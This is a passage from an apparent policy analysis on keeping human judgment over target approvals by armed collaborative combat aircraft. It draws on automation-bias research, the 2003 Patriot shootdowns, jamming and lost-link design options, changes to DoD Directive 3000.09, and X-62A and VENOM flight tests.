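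People have supervised far more machines outside air combat. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study with the drone delivery company Wing, traces the theory that more aircraft mean worse performance to work on ground robots in the early 2010s. More autonomy can offset some of the effect. This supports Kunkel's view that flying the aircraft need not be the bottleneck. But a delivery pilot does not decide whether to destroy anything, and better flying software does not make that decision faster.

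The military's own trials are harder to use because neither the U.S. Air Force nor the Navy appears to have published how often its pilots approved a wrong target or refused a right one. The Air Force said its XQ-58 flights in Florida reduced pilot workload. Navy F-35 pilots have used touchscreens to direct simulated CCAs against complex threats in the Joint Simulation Environment, according to NextGen Defense. Kunkel based his larger ratios on tests and simulations whose details are not public either.

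### Why pilots come to accept what the software proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and experience does not eliminate it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that interface design can contribute to the bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

Even a conscientious pilot could drift into this bias for good reasons. Suppose the software is right about 95 of every 100 targets it proposes, and the pilot judges as well as the trained French crews did, misjudging a quarter of both the good and the bad proposals. The pilot will stop about four of the five wrong shots but also refuse about 24 of the 95 good ones, and some of those enemy aircraft will shoot back. A squadron would notice the missed chances much sooner than the mistakes it had avoided, so the pilot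 would learn to approve shots unless something looked clearly wrong. The pilot would then be right more often overall, but might let most of the wrong shots through.

More accurate software leaves fewer wrong shots to stop, but it also makes it harder for the pilot to stay attentive. If only one proposed shot in a thousand is wrong, a pilot could go through an entire war without a good reason to refuse one, and would probably not still be checking carefully by the 900th.

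Early scores also have a lasting effect on trust. In one of Scielzo and Lin's missions, the first three scores were correct and the last two were wrong, but participants' trust stayed close to its level after the early scores. An enemy who understood this might hold back its best decoys until the CCAs had made a few correct identifications.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of people approving a machine's mistake involves the Army's Patriot batteries in the Iraq war. On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery.

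The inquiry summary in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many failures. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, so a descending jet could meet the criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded challenge, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded a simpler set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had poor information about other aircraft in the air.

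The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They reacted quickly, fired early and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

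The trained crew shot down a friendly aircraft even though they had only one track to judge, about a minute to judge it, and no aircraft to fly. They met the formal requirement for human judgment, but they had no information that contradicted the computer and no reason to look for any.

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army added a human step, which also failed. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this change. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned against relying on its automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready.

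Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only for the crews to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. A launcher fired and destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The two accidents made up 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements in that phase of the war, according to an earlier report by Hawley for the Army Research Laboratory.

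The second accident may matter more for CCAs because it did not depend on anyone trusting a label too much. The officer's order had a different effect on the machine than he intended. An F-22 pilot who tells a CCA to get into position against a track could make the same mistake if, in some mode, the software treats that order as consent to fire. The directive requires clear controls to prevent such confusion, and the F/A-18 accident is a good reason to test those controls with tired people under pressure.

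Accounts differ somewhat on whom to blame. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, worried about the crews' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought the software, and on the distance between the contractors who wrote it and the soldiers who used it. Both explanations have some merit, but the British findings fit the second rather well, because telling a crew to be more vigilant would not have narrowed the computer's criteria or loaded the missing codes.

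A CCA pilot's problem is closer to distraction than to boredom, but distraction may have much the same effect if a proposal to fire arrives while the pilot is thinking about something else and has only the software's label to judge it by.

### Remedies that keep a judgment about each target

Cropsey's remedy is a simpler display. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot who has written about trust in CCAs, gives a good example from the development of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile. Engineers planned to show on a gauge whether the missile had detected its target. A test pilot objected that nobody should have to look away from an enemy to read a gauge, so the engineers used a sound to give pilots the same information.

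Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, dislikes tablets for the same reason and wants the CCA controls built into the fighter's displays. But two people interviewed in TWZ's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying* said that handing a pilot a tablet during testing is quicker and easier than changing the jet's software.

Simplifying a display can also remove information a pilot would need to refuse a shot. Penney notes that F-22 and F-35 pilots occasionally have to check the separate inputs behind the combined picture and discard a misleading one. A better display might give a conspicuous warning only when the sensors disagree, because that is when the pilot's judgment can add something.

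A second crew member could judge the CCAs' targets while the pilot flew. McDonnell gave the F-4 fighter a second cockpit because its engineers feared that one pilot could not fly, work the radar and fire radar-guided missiles. Better electronics later allowed the F-15 to return to a single seat. The F-15E still has a second seat, but the F-22 and F-35 do not.

For those jets, the extra person would have to be in another aircraft or on the ground. A controller in a radar plane is not in a dogfight and probably has a wider view of the battle, so using one seems the best way to get careful judgments about individual targets. But the link to the CCA would be longer, and Kunkel thinks an enemy is less likely to cut the link between a CCA and a crewed aircraft flying next to it. A person with no other job can also still fail, as the Patriot crews did. And if both the pilot and the controller can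 refuse a shot, each may assume that the other has checked it.

A cap on the number of armed aircraft per pilot would also preserve individual judgments, and it need not limit the total number of CCAs each pilot directs. A pilot might direct eight, two carrying missiles and six carrying sensors or jammers, and face far fewer requests to shoot than if all eight were armed. One objection is that the Air Force wants CCAs partly to bring more missiles to the fight.

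A cap on simultaneous requests might have fewer drawbacks. The software would show the pilot one proposed target at a time, and the other CCAs would hold their fire until their turn, missing some chances to shoot. The software would also decide the order of requests, which could determine which enemy aircraft survived, so a person should probably set the priorities beforehand.

Another possibility is to let software fly the pilot's own jet for a while, which frees the pilot's hands. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes this arrangement and its main difficulty, which is that the pilot then has to divide attention between supervising the autopilot and everything else.

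### Remedies that replace it with a judgment about a plan

Approving targets by group reduces the number of decisions. A pilot who spends 20 seconds on a flight of four target aircraft and approves an attack on all of them has spent an average of five seconds on each. The approval can still be a judgment about every target if the pilot has looked at all four tracks, but a pilot who looked only at the leader and assumed the rest were the same has judged the formation as a whole.

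Standing permission goes further by removing almost all of the pilot's workload for individual shots. The judgment behind it may be better than an overloaded pilot could offer, but it is about a plan rather than each shot.

The Air Force could shift from having pilots judge targets to having them judge plans without anyone deciding to make that change. Penney distinguishes close control, in which a flight leader tells a wingman exactly what to do, from loose control, in which the leader sets a goal and the wingman decides how to meet it. Leaders use loose control with wingmen they trust, but also when they are too busy for close control. She points out that software is most likely to need close control in confusing situations, when an overworked pilot most needs to use loose control. If a CCA offers both kinds of approval, pilots will probably approve plans in the hardest situations and individual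 targets in the easy ones, roughly the opposite of what a cautious designer would want.

Designers could prevent this by removing the broader kind of approval, or by making the CCA hold its fire when the pilot stops answering. Either change would make the aircraft less useful in the fights the Air Force is buying it for, so someone senior should make the choice rather than leave it to a tablet's default settings.

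### What a senior review would need to see

A senior review would consider human judgment before development and again before fielding. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is a good reason to run the main experiments early, while engineers can still change the display or the number of aircraft per pilot.

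The officials would need to see fighter pilots flying their own simulated jets against an enemy who shoots back, with the planned number of armed CCAs and some requests arriving at the same time. Demonstrations and questionnaires would not be enough. The testers should mix wrong proposals in with the right ones and not tell the pilots afterward which were which. They should report both how many wrong shots the pilots approved and how many good ones they refused, because a pilot could score perfectly on either measure alone by always giving the same answer.

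The same proposals should go to a controller on the ground and to pilots who are not flying. Comparing their decisions with those of pilots who are flying would show how much flying impairs judgment, which the French experiment could not show. It would also help to record what pilots do, not just how much they say they trust the software. USAARL, the Army's aeromedical research laboratory, has tried this with 17 military aviators, measuring how long they left automation on, how often they chose to use it and how often they used it in response to a prompt.

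Such a test would have to be fairly large, because wrong proposals must be rare enough for pilots to get used to saying yes. Suppose the officials want 95 percent confidence that pilots approve fewer than one in ten wrong proposals. If the pilots reject every wrong proposal, the testers need to plant 29 of them. With one wrong proposal in every 20, that means 580 proposals, or 58 flights with ten proposals each. If the pilots approve a single wrong proposal, the testers need 46 wrong proposals and 92 flights. The calculation assumes that each wrong proposal is an independent test, so the flights should involve many pilots and different kinds of mistake.

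Flying 92 sorties with real jets would be expensive, but simulating them takes a few weeks. Cropsey told the same conference that he wants to do the trial and error in simulation first.

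## How much time and radio contact a pilot will have

A pilot judging a shot needs time to examine the evidence and a working link to the aircraft that will fire. People who think war will force humans out of the decision expect pilots to have too little time and radio contact. The Air Force does not appear to have published timings from long-range air combat or measurements of how a CCA's data link performs under jamming. Simple calculations can still show which assumptions matter most.

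### A clock for a long-range fight

Suppose an F-22's CCAs approach a group of enemy fighters head-on, with each side flying at about 950 kilometers an hour. The distance between them shrinks by about 530 meters every second. If the software proposes targets at 80 kilometers and the pilot must finish deciding before the distance reaches 30 kilometers, the pilot has about 94 seconds (50,000 / 530). With eight shots to approve, that is about 12 seconds for each.

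In general:

time per shot = share of attention × (starting distance − final distance) / (closing speed × number of shots)

The share of attention is the fraction of the time the pilot can spend on the CCAs' targets instead of flying. The table changes one assumption at a time and then combines the three unfavorable changes. Four shots would use up the missiles of two CCAs carrying two each.

| Assumption | Total time | Each of eight shots | Each of four shots |
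|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 94 s | 12 s | 24 s |
| Software proposes targets at 120 km | 170 s | 21 s | 42 s |
| Software proposes targets at 50 km | 38 s | 5 s | 9 s |
| Closing speed is 800 m/s | 63 s | 8 s | 16 s |
| Flying takes half the pilot's attention | 47 s | 6 s | 12 s |
| Last three together | 13 s | 2 s | 3 s |

The pilot's time depends heavily on the starting distance, which depends more on sensors than on the pilot. If a radar plane helps the software identify the enemy 40 kilometers farther away, the pilot gains 75 seconds. The software would identify stealthy enemy aircraft at shorter range, leaving the pilot less time.

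It is hard to say how many seconds are enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed the five-second legal minimum, writes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps much less after about seven. By that standard, 12 seconds is more than enough. But the research it cites includes a laboratory study of automated driving, and locating other cars is probably easier than deciding whether a distant track is hostile. The trained French aircrew spent about six seconds on each drone's proposal and still got a quarter of them wrong. If a careful judgment takes 20 seconds, as in the span of control example, a pilot has time to judge four shots in 94 seconds.

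This timing also depends on the enemy not interrupting. Suppose enemy software fires the moment the distance reaches 80 kilometers, and its missiles average 1,000 meters per second. They would reach the CCAs in a little over a minute. A pilot who takes 12 seconds over each shot could still shoot back, but could approve only five shots before the missiles arrived, not eight.

At this closing speed, the distance shrinks by 6.4 kilometers while a pilot thinks for 12 seconds. A missile with 20 kilometers more range could give the pilot back about 38 seconds, enough for three careful approvals of that length. An air force whose opponents are able to shoot first might do better to buy such missiles, or better sensors, than to remove the pilot from the decision.

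### Defense against a missile

The calculation is very different when the target is an incoming missile. Suppose a CCA flying beside the F-22 detects one 15 kilometers away, closing at 1,200 meters per second. It will reach the F-22 in 12.5 seconds. To destroy it at least 3 kilometers from the F-22, the CCA has to hit it within 10 seconds, and the CCA's own missile takes perhaps five seconds to reach it. If the software takes two seconds to form a track and launch, the pilot has three seconds to understand the warning and approve the launch. If two missiles are incoming, the pilot doesn't have time to judge each one separately.

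These numbers are also invented, and it is unclear whether the first CCAs could shoot down a missile. Even detecting the missile at twice the distance would add only 12.5 seconds. The case for letting software decide is strong here, and both the five-second proposal and Directive 3000.09 make exceptions for this kind of defense.

Shooting back at the fighter that launched the missile is less urgent. It may stop the fighter from guiding its missile, but only after the CCA's own missile gets there, which could take most of a minute over a long distance. A pilot could usually spend several seconds on that decision without losing much. A rule that let a CCA shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but not at crewed aircraft, would therefore cover most of the cases in which a human is too slow.

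More time would not guarantee a good decision. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, according to the official British inquiry, and mistakenly fired before they had used all of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the operator had less than ten seconds, but the inquiry's figure is probably more reliable.

### How a fighter talks to a wingman

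A fighter sends orders to a CCA by radio, and the CCA sends back its position, its condition and what its sensors detect. The link between F-35s shows one way to protect such messages. Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* describes a link that operates at 12 to 18 gigahertz and uses narrow beams, which the aircraft can point at each other. An enemy outside the beam has trouble intercepting the messages. It is unclear how closely the CCA's link will resemble this one.

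FlightGlobal reported that Collins had tested a directional link for uncrewed aircraft by carrying it under the wing of a small jet. The company said the link sent video and control data with "minimal detection". But the receiver was on the ground, so the test did not require two maneuvering aircraft to keep their beams pointed at each other.

Jamming works by drowning out the signal at the receiver. Radio power spreads out and weakens with the square of the distance, so a rough formula for the contest is:

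jamming / signal = (jammer's power / sender's power) × (link distance / jammer's distance)² × leakage

Power here includes the effect of focusing the signal into a beam. Leakage is the receiving antenna's sensitivity toward the jammer divided by its sensitivity toward the friendly aircraft. A directional antenna that faces away from the jammer might have a leakage of 1/100.

Suppose an enemy jammer is 120 kilometers straight ahead of the F-22 and 1,000 times as powerful as the friendly transmitters. The CCA flies between the F-22 and the jammer.

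| Message | Link distance | Jammer to receiver | Leakage | Jamming / signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 to a CCA 20 km ahead | 20 km | 100 km | 1/100 | 0.4 |
| F-22 to a CCA 60 km ahead | 60 km | 60 km | 1/100 | 10 |
| CCA 20 km ahead back to the F-22 | 20 km | 120 km | 1 | 28 |
| Satellite to a CCA 20 km ahead | 1,000 km | 100 km | 1/100 | 1,000 |

The nearby fighter's orders arrive stronger than the jamming, while the satellite's arrive 1,000 times weaker. Real satellite links make up some of the difference with stronger transmitters and larger antennas, but an enemy can also jam the satellite's receiver. In the U.S. military's May 2026 test with an F-35 on the ground, the pilot's commands reached an airborne MQ-20, standing in for a CCA, through a low-orbit satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. A satellite link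 could be a useful backup, but it is probably the wrong link to rely on for permission to fire.

The advantage of being close to the fighter shrinks quickly as the CCA moves ahead. At 60 kilometers, the jamming is ten times stronger than the signal carrying the fighter's orders. The Air Force wants to send CCAs forward so that they take the risks, but this puts them where radio contact is weakest. A second CCA halfway back could relay messages, which would quadruple the signal strength at the receiver.

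Jamming is also more likely to block one direction of the link than the other. The CCA receives orders through an antenna pointed back at the fighter, away from the enemy, while the fighter has to receive signals from the direction of the CCA and any jammer beyond it. A pilot might therefore still be able to send permission to fire after losing the CCA's picture of the target, and a simple "link is working" light would not show that loss. A careful design would accept the pilot's approval only if the evidence for that target had arrived recently. The pilot could often restore the picture by flying to one side, so that the jammer was no longer in line with the CCA.

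A receiver can recover a message even when the jamming is somewhat stronger than the signal, if the sender spreads the signal over many frequencies or hops between them in a pattern that only friendly aircraft know. ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* warns that these methods give limited protection against detection by advanced equipment, and that lowering the power to stay hidden makes the signal easier to jam. A pilot in a stealthy jet may therefore choose to stay silent for a while, and the CCA would lose contact without any enemy action.

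### What Ukraine shows about jets

The war in Ukraine is the best public evidence that armed forces respond to jamming by letting weapons make some decisions themselves, though in different ways. Just Security describes Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight, recognize targets and detonate after losing the radio signal. By contrast, the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select targets by itself without radio contact.

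Both drones therefore have a way to operate under jamming, but only the V2U's method removes the human choice of target. This is good evidence against the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to removing that choice. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to CCAs, because small drones usually fly low, where hills and buildings block their signals, and often close to enemy jammers. A jet at high altitude has a clear line of sight to a fighter 20 kilometers away and can carry better antennas.

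Jets also have some disadvantages. China could use much more powerful jammers against them than the ones that stop cheap drones, and an air battle may last only a few minutes. Losing contact for 30 seconds may not matter much on a drone's long flight toward an airfield, but it would use up almost a third of the 94-second clock. No public record seems to show how well an armed uncrewed jet's link to a nearby fighter holds up against a capable enemy. For software updates, Hayhurst and colleagues assume the worst and want electronic warfare experts stationed near the front so that CCAs don't have to rely on "vulnerable datalinks".

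### Four designs for a lost link

Pilots call losing the connection to an uncrewed aircraft a lost link. Designers have to decide in advance what a CCA will do when this happens. The table lists four options and how the directive seems to classify each, assuming that the aircraft otherwise shoots only at targets a pilot has selected.

| Design | What the CCA does | Category | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
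| Go home | Leaves the fight by a preset route | Semi-autonomous | An enemy can remove its missiles by jamming it |
| Hold fire | Keeps flying and tries to reconnect | Semi-autonomous | It may be unable to shoot back |
| Finish an approved attack | Shoots only at aircraft the pilot selected before the loss | Semi-autonomous | Nobody can cancel the attack |
| Continue within preset limits | Shoots at anything of a given description in an area until time runs out | Autonomous | Nobody can correct a mistaken choice of target |

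Returning to base when the link fails is the safest choice for other aircraft in the area, but a poor one against an enemy who jams often. It would also be wasteful when the link fails for ten seconds because a turn has put the CCA's wing between the two antennas.

A CCA that holds its fire can still track enemy aircraft, make them waste missiles, or fly back toward the fighter until the link returns. In the jamming example, moving from 60 kilometers ahead of the fighter to 20 would reduce the jamming from ten times the signal to less than half the signal. This would take about 75 seconds if the two aircraft flew toward each other at the speeds in the engagement clock. An enemy who can jam one place may therefore only be able to delay a CCA's shots.

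Letting a CCA finish an attack that the pilot approved before losing contact keeps a human judgment about every target. It also helps with the shortage of time, because the pilot can approve a shot early. The approval should cover only the aircraft the pilot approved as a target, tracked without a break, and it should expire soon, because without contact the pilot cannot tell the CCA that the target has turned out to be friendly. A one-minute approval would cover most of the flying needed to get into position for a shot that was already close.

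Letting the aircraft continue within preset limits gives the greatest military benefit when contact fails for a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that some believe autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest military case for removing human oversight, but says mistaken attacks and escalation are also most likely then, because nobody can recall the weapon. A design that lets the aircraft take offensive shots without contact needs senior review or a waiver, even if the Air Force expects pilots to be in contact most of the time.

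These designs can be combined. After losing contact, a CCA could finish an attack approved within the last minute, then hold its fire and fly back toward the fighter. If it had not reconnected by the time its fuel ran low, it would go home. It would remain semi-autonomous throughout. This combination seems a sensible default for the first aircraft, since they carry few missiles and would not often have several approved attacks waiting.

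Designers also have to decide what happens when contact returns. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, raises the question of what evidence a machine should need before it regains a permission that it lost along with the supporting evidence. According to the article, an enemy can manipulate this recovery. For example, the enemy might stop jamming for a few seconds so that a CCA resumes an attack based on an old or false picture. The safest rule would be for the CCA to authenticate the pilot's message, send a fresh picture of the target and wait for a new approval.

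#### Self-defense without contact

The directive exempts autonomous defenses from senior review only if they are operator-supervised, and whether a jammed CCA can meet that condition is debatable. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), the part of the exemption that covers networked defense of places and vehicles with people in them still lets a weapon fire if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. That could save lives when an enemy jams a network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon malfunctions.

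The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene in time, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If an operator loses the ability to intervene as soon as someone jams a collaborative combat aircraft, the aircraft does not seem to meet this definition.

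Under the stricter reading of the definition, which fits the text better, a CCA that keeps choosing targets for its own defense after losing contact would need senior review. The Air Force could argue that the definition concerns the weapon's design, and that a CCA with a good link is designed for supervision even if the link sometimes fails. That reading is possible, but it would make "supervised" mean very little in the conditions for which the Air Force is buying the aircraft.

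### What happened to the 2012 rule on lost contact

The first version of the directive, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". If that happened, the weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorized person had already selected them. Under this rule, a jammed CCA could have finished an approved attack but could not have selected and attacked new targets.

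The Pentagon dropped the sentence in 2023, and neither the criteria for senior review nor the definitions contain an equivalent rule. The directive now mentions degraded communications only in its list of possible causes of failure.

Even without the 2012 rule, the Air Force would have to ask senior officials before fielding a CCA that hunted for enemy aircraft while jammed. A CCA that picks new targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon under the current definitions, so it needs senior review or a waiver. Senior officials could also approve exceptions to the 2012 rule, so dropping it changed less for offensive shots than it might seem to.

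Removing the 2012 rule on lost contact matters more for self-defense. That rule specifically covered weapons carried by uncrewed aircraft, and in 2012 there was no exemption for defending those aircraft. Now a CCA that defends itself may avoid senior review, and whether it can still do so without contact depends on the disputed meaning of "operator-supervised". The old rule would have been a useful limit on the new exemption. Without it, program offices can also no longer point engineers to one plain requirement about lost links.

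No official appears to have explained the deletion. Horowitz played down the revision to reporters, but he was describing it as a whole. Human Rights Watch reported that an unnamed Pentagon official did explain another deletion, telling civil society groups that the revision removed a reference to losing "control" of a weapon because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. That explanation does not fit the sentence about lost contact, which did not use the word.

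Scharre (2023) compared the two versions in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* but did not comment on the missing sentence. He had said he would mention only the most significant changes, so he may have considered the sentence redundant. The drafters may have too, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already limits it to targets an operator has selected, whether or not the radio works. Redundancy is the most likely explanation for the omission, but this is a guess.

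### What a jammed aircraft must do now

The current directive still requires, more generally, that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended limits "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

In 2023 the Pentagon made this duty stricter for a jammed aircraft by changing one word. The 2012 directive required a weapon that could not stay within its time limit to end the engagement or "seek" more input from a person. The current version replaces "seek" with "obtain", so a CCA that gets no reply to its requests has to end the engagement.

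Jamming alone, however, does not trigger the duty. Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to attack one track within three minutes in a certain area, and the link fails after one minute. The CCA may continue, because it can still do what the pilot intended. If three minutes pass before it has a good shot, or if the target leaves the area, it has to break off. If the pilot or commander had also made radio contact a condition of the attack, it would have to break off as soon as the link failed.

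The duty therefore restrains a jammed CCA only as much as its orders do. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the orders could allow an hour and an area the size of Portugal. A CCA also needs to know where it is to stay within a boundary, and an enemy who jams its data link may well jam satellite navigation too. Engineers would have to estimate how far the CCA's calculated position could have drifted from its true position and keep the aircraft that much farther inside the boundary.

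Ending an engagement is much harder after launch, because if an AIM-120 stops receiving corrections, its own radar may pick up a different aircraft. Engineers should therefore design the CCA to check, before firing, that the missile's whole flight will fall within the CCA's limits. If an approval expires in 20 seconds and the missile needs 40 seconds to reach the target, the CCA should not fire.

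The Air Force does not appear to have published a policy on what a CCA does when it loses its radio link. In July 2026 it promised command and control "at all times," which suggests that a CCA would stop shooting if its link were jammed, unless the service counts an attack the pilot approved beforehand as under the operator's command. The Air Force could say which applies without revealing how long an approval lasts or how the link resists jamming.

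## Whether tests can show that the software picks the right targets

A CCA that finishes an approved attack after losing its link has to recognize the right aircraft without help. Even when the link works, the pilot judges most aircraft at long range by a label that software produced. The value of a person's approval therefore depends partly on how often the software is right, and nobody appears to have published that rate for a CCA. Public tests have shown that software can fly a fighter and fight with it, but they have hardly addressed whether it can tell an enemy from a friend.

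Testers can score how well software flies by comparing the aircraft's path with the one ordered and checking that it didn't break the aircraft or hit anything. They can score how well it fights, which means getting into a position to shoot before the opponent does, by whether it wins. To score how well it identifies targets, they need to put hostile, friendly and neutral aircraft in the sky without telling the software which is which. A mock dogfight usually has only one other aircraft, and everyone knows it is the enemy, so software that could not tell a fighter from an airliner might still win every time.

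### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known tests used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force heavily modified for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School first flew it under AI control in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from simulation results.

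In 2023 AI software flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the software had trained on billions of simulated engagements and consistently beat people in simulation. But the simulation had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers had to add one before the live fights. The testers started with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, often with the jets within 2,000 feet of each other. The results are classified. The U.S. Air Force reported that safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to.

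The X-62A test was an impressive test of flying and, to a lesser extent, of fighting. It did not test identification, because the crewed F-16 sent its own data to the X-62A throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. People also locked on to the target while the AI flew. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School at the time, later told Aerospace America that the X-62A's software had "perfect" information. The same jet's flying impressed Frank Kendall, and its software presumably did not have to identify the enemy on his flight either.

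### From perfect information to real sensors

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI-controlled jets now routinely fly mock dogfights. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its software had also flown the X-62A through maneuvers to evade missiles, Army Recognition reported. A test in April, called HAVE HEAT, was more relevant to targeting. The X-62A carried a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat, and its software used the live data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. This time the AI itself locked on to the target, according to a test wing spokesman cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

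An infrared sensor is useful against stealthy aircraft, and radio jamming does not affect it. But at long range it may detect little more than a warm dot, which is better evidence of an aircraft's location than of its identity. The public accounts of HAVE HEAT describe one type of target, supplied by the testers, and mention no friendly or civilian aircraft that the software had to leave alone. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test of rules to stop the software from exceeding limits set by its operator. Those rules could help a CCA stay inside an assigned area, but they would not prevent it from choosing the wrong aircraft there.

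VENOM, a joint program of DARPA and the Air Force, has fitted ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets AI fly them. The jets began flying in June 2026, and AI first took control in July while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The pilot can take back control with a switch. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA mentioned any weapons when describing these flights.

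Valpiani, who managed the program for DARPA until July, called VENOM a "sea change" because the software has to use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet. He described a plan that starts with dogfights, moves to single opponents at growing distances, and then adds wingmen until four jets fight four. The plan also includes electronic warfare and simulated missiles at some point. DARPA's part of this work, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims at combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, and the software is supposed to go to the CCA program afterward. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that in August AIR's new manager still described the move from one aircraft to several as a plan.

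Valpiani wants to find out how the software copes with uncertainty and deception, which is the closest the public plans come to testing identification. DARPA (2026) quotes him saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. Even a four-against-four fight could leave out the hardest question, which is whether the software can tell hostile aircraft from others. If every aircraft on the other side is hostile, the software only has to sort targets. To test identification, the testers would need to add an airliner, a damaged friendly jet and perhaps a neutral country's patrol.

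### What the CCA flights add

The CCAs' own flights have mostly tested whether the aircraft can fly and carry out orders. In February 2026 a person on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A and its mission software executed them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A*. On April 6 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, a fault the company fixed with new software. Unlike a fault that causes a crash, a fault in identification could go unnoticed for months if every aircraft in the tests really was a target.

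Both CCAs have since fired missiles, but at digital targets. Reports differ on whether the missiles were live. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) described the July missile as live, but an Air Force spokesperson cited by Air Force Times called it inert. D'Urso called the YFQ-42A's missile live. "Live" may mean only that a real missile left the aircraft. ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025) reports that Australia's MQ-28 fired at a real target drone, but that a crewed F/A-18F had identified the target.

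| American test | Source of the target data | Human role | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulation | Safety pilot on board | Simulated |
| X-62A against crewed F-16s, 2023 | The F-16 itself | Locked on to the target; could switch the AI off | None fired |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Live infrared sensor | Crew on board | None reported |
| VENOM, July 2026 | None reported | Pilot could switch the AI off | None reported |
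| CCA missile shots, July and November 2026 | Digital target | Operator ordered the July shot; Air Force policy reserves every release for a person | Real AIM-120 missiles |

Only the missile shots required anyone to authorize the release of a real weapon. In the other tests, the software had no weapon to release, so those tests can't show whether it would use that authority well.

### The turn that a test pilot had to correct

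Major Greg Search overrode an inappropriate turn by ordering the aircraft onto the planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. This is the most detailed public example of a person correcting this kind of software in flight. Search says that staying inside an area on a map is easy for a human, who has common sense, and for a normal autopilot, which follows fixed rules. He does not name the aircraft or explain what caused the turn.

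Supervision worked here, but in very favorable conditions. Search could compare the turn with a boundary he already knew, he had a correction ready, and the mistake unfolded slowly enough to reverse. A pilot who sees the label "hostile" on a distant track may have none of these advantages. No boundary on the map shows that the label is wrong, and nobody can reverse a missile hit. The episode is decent evidence that a person can catch bad flying, but weak evidence that the same person would catch a bad identification.

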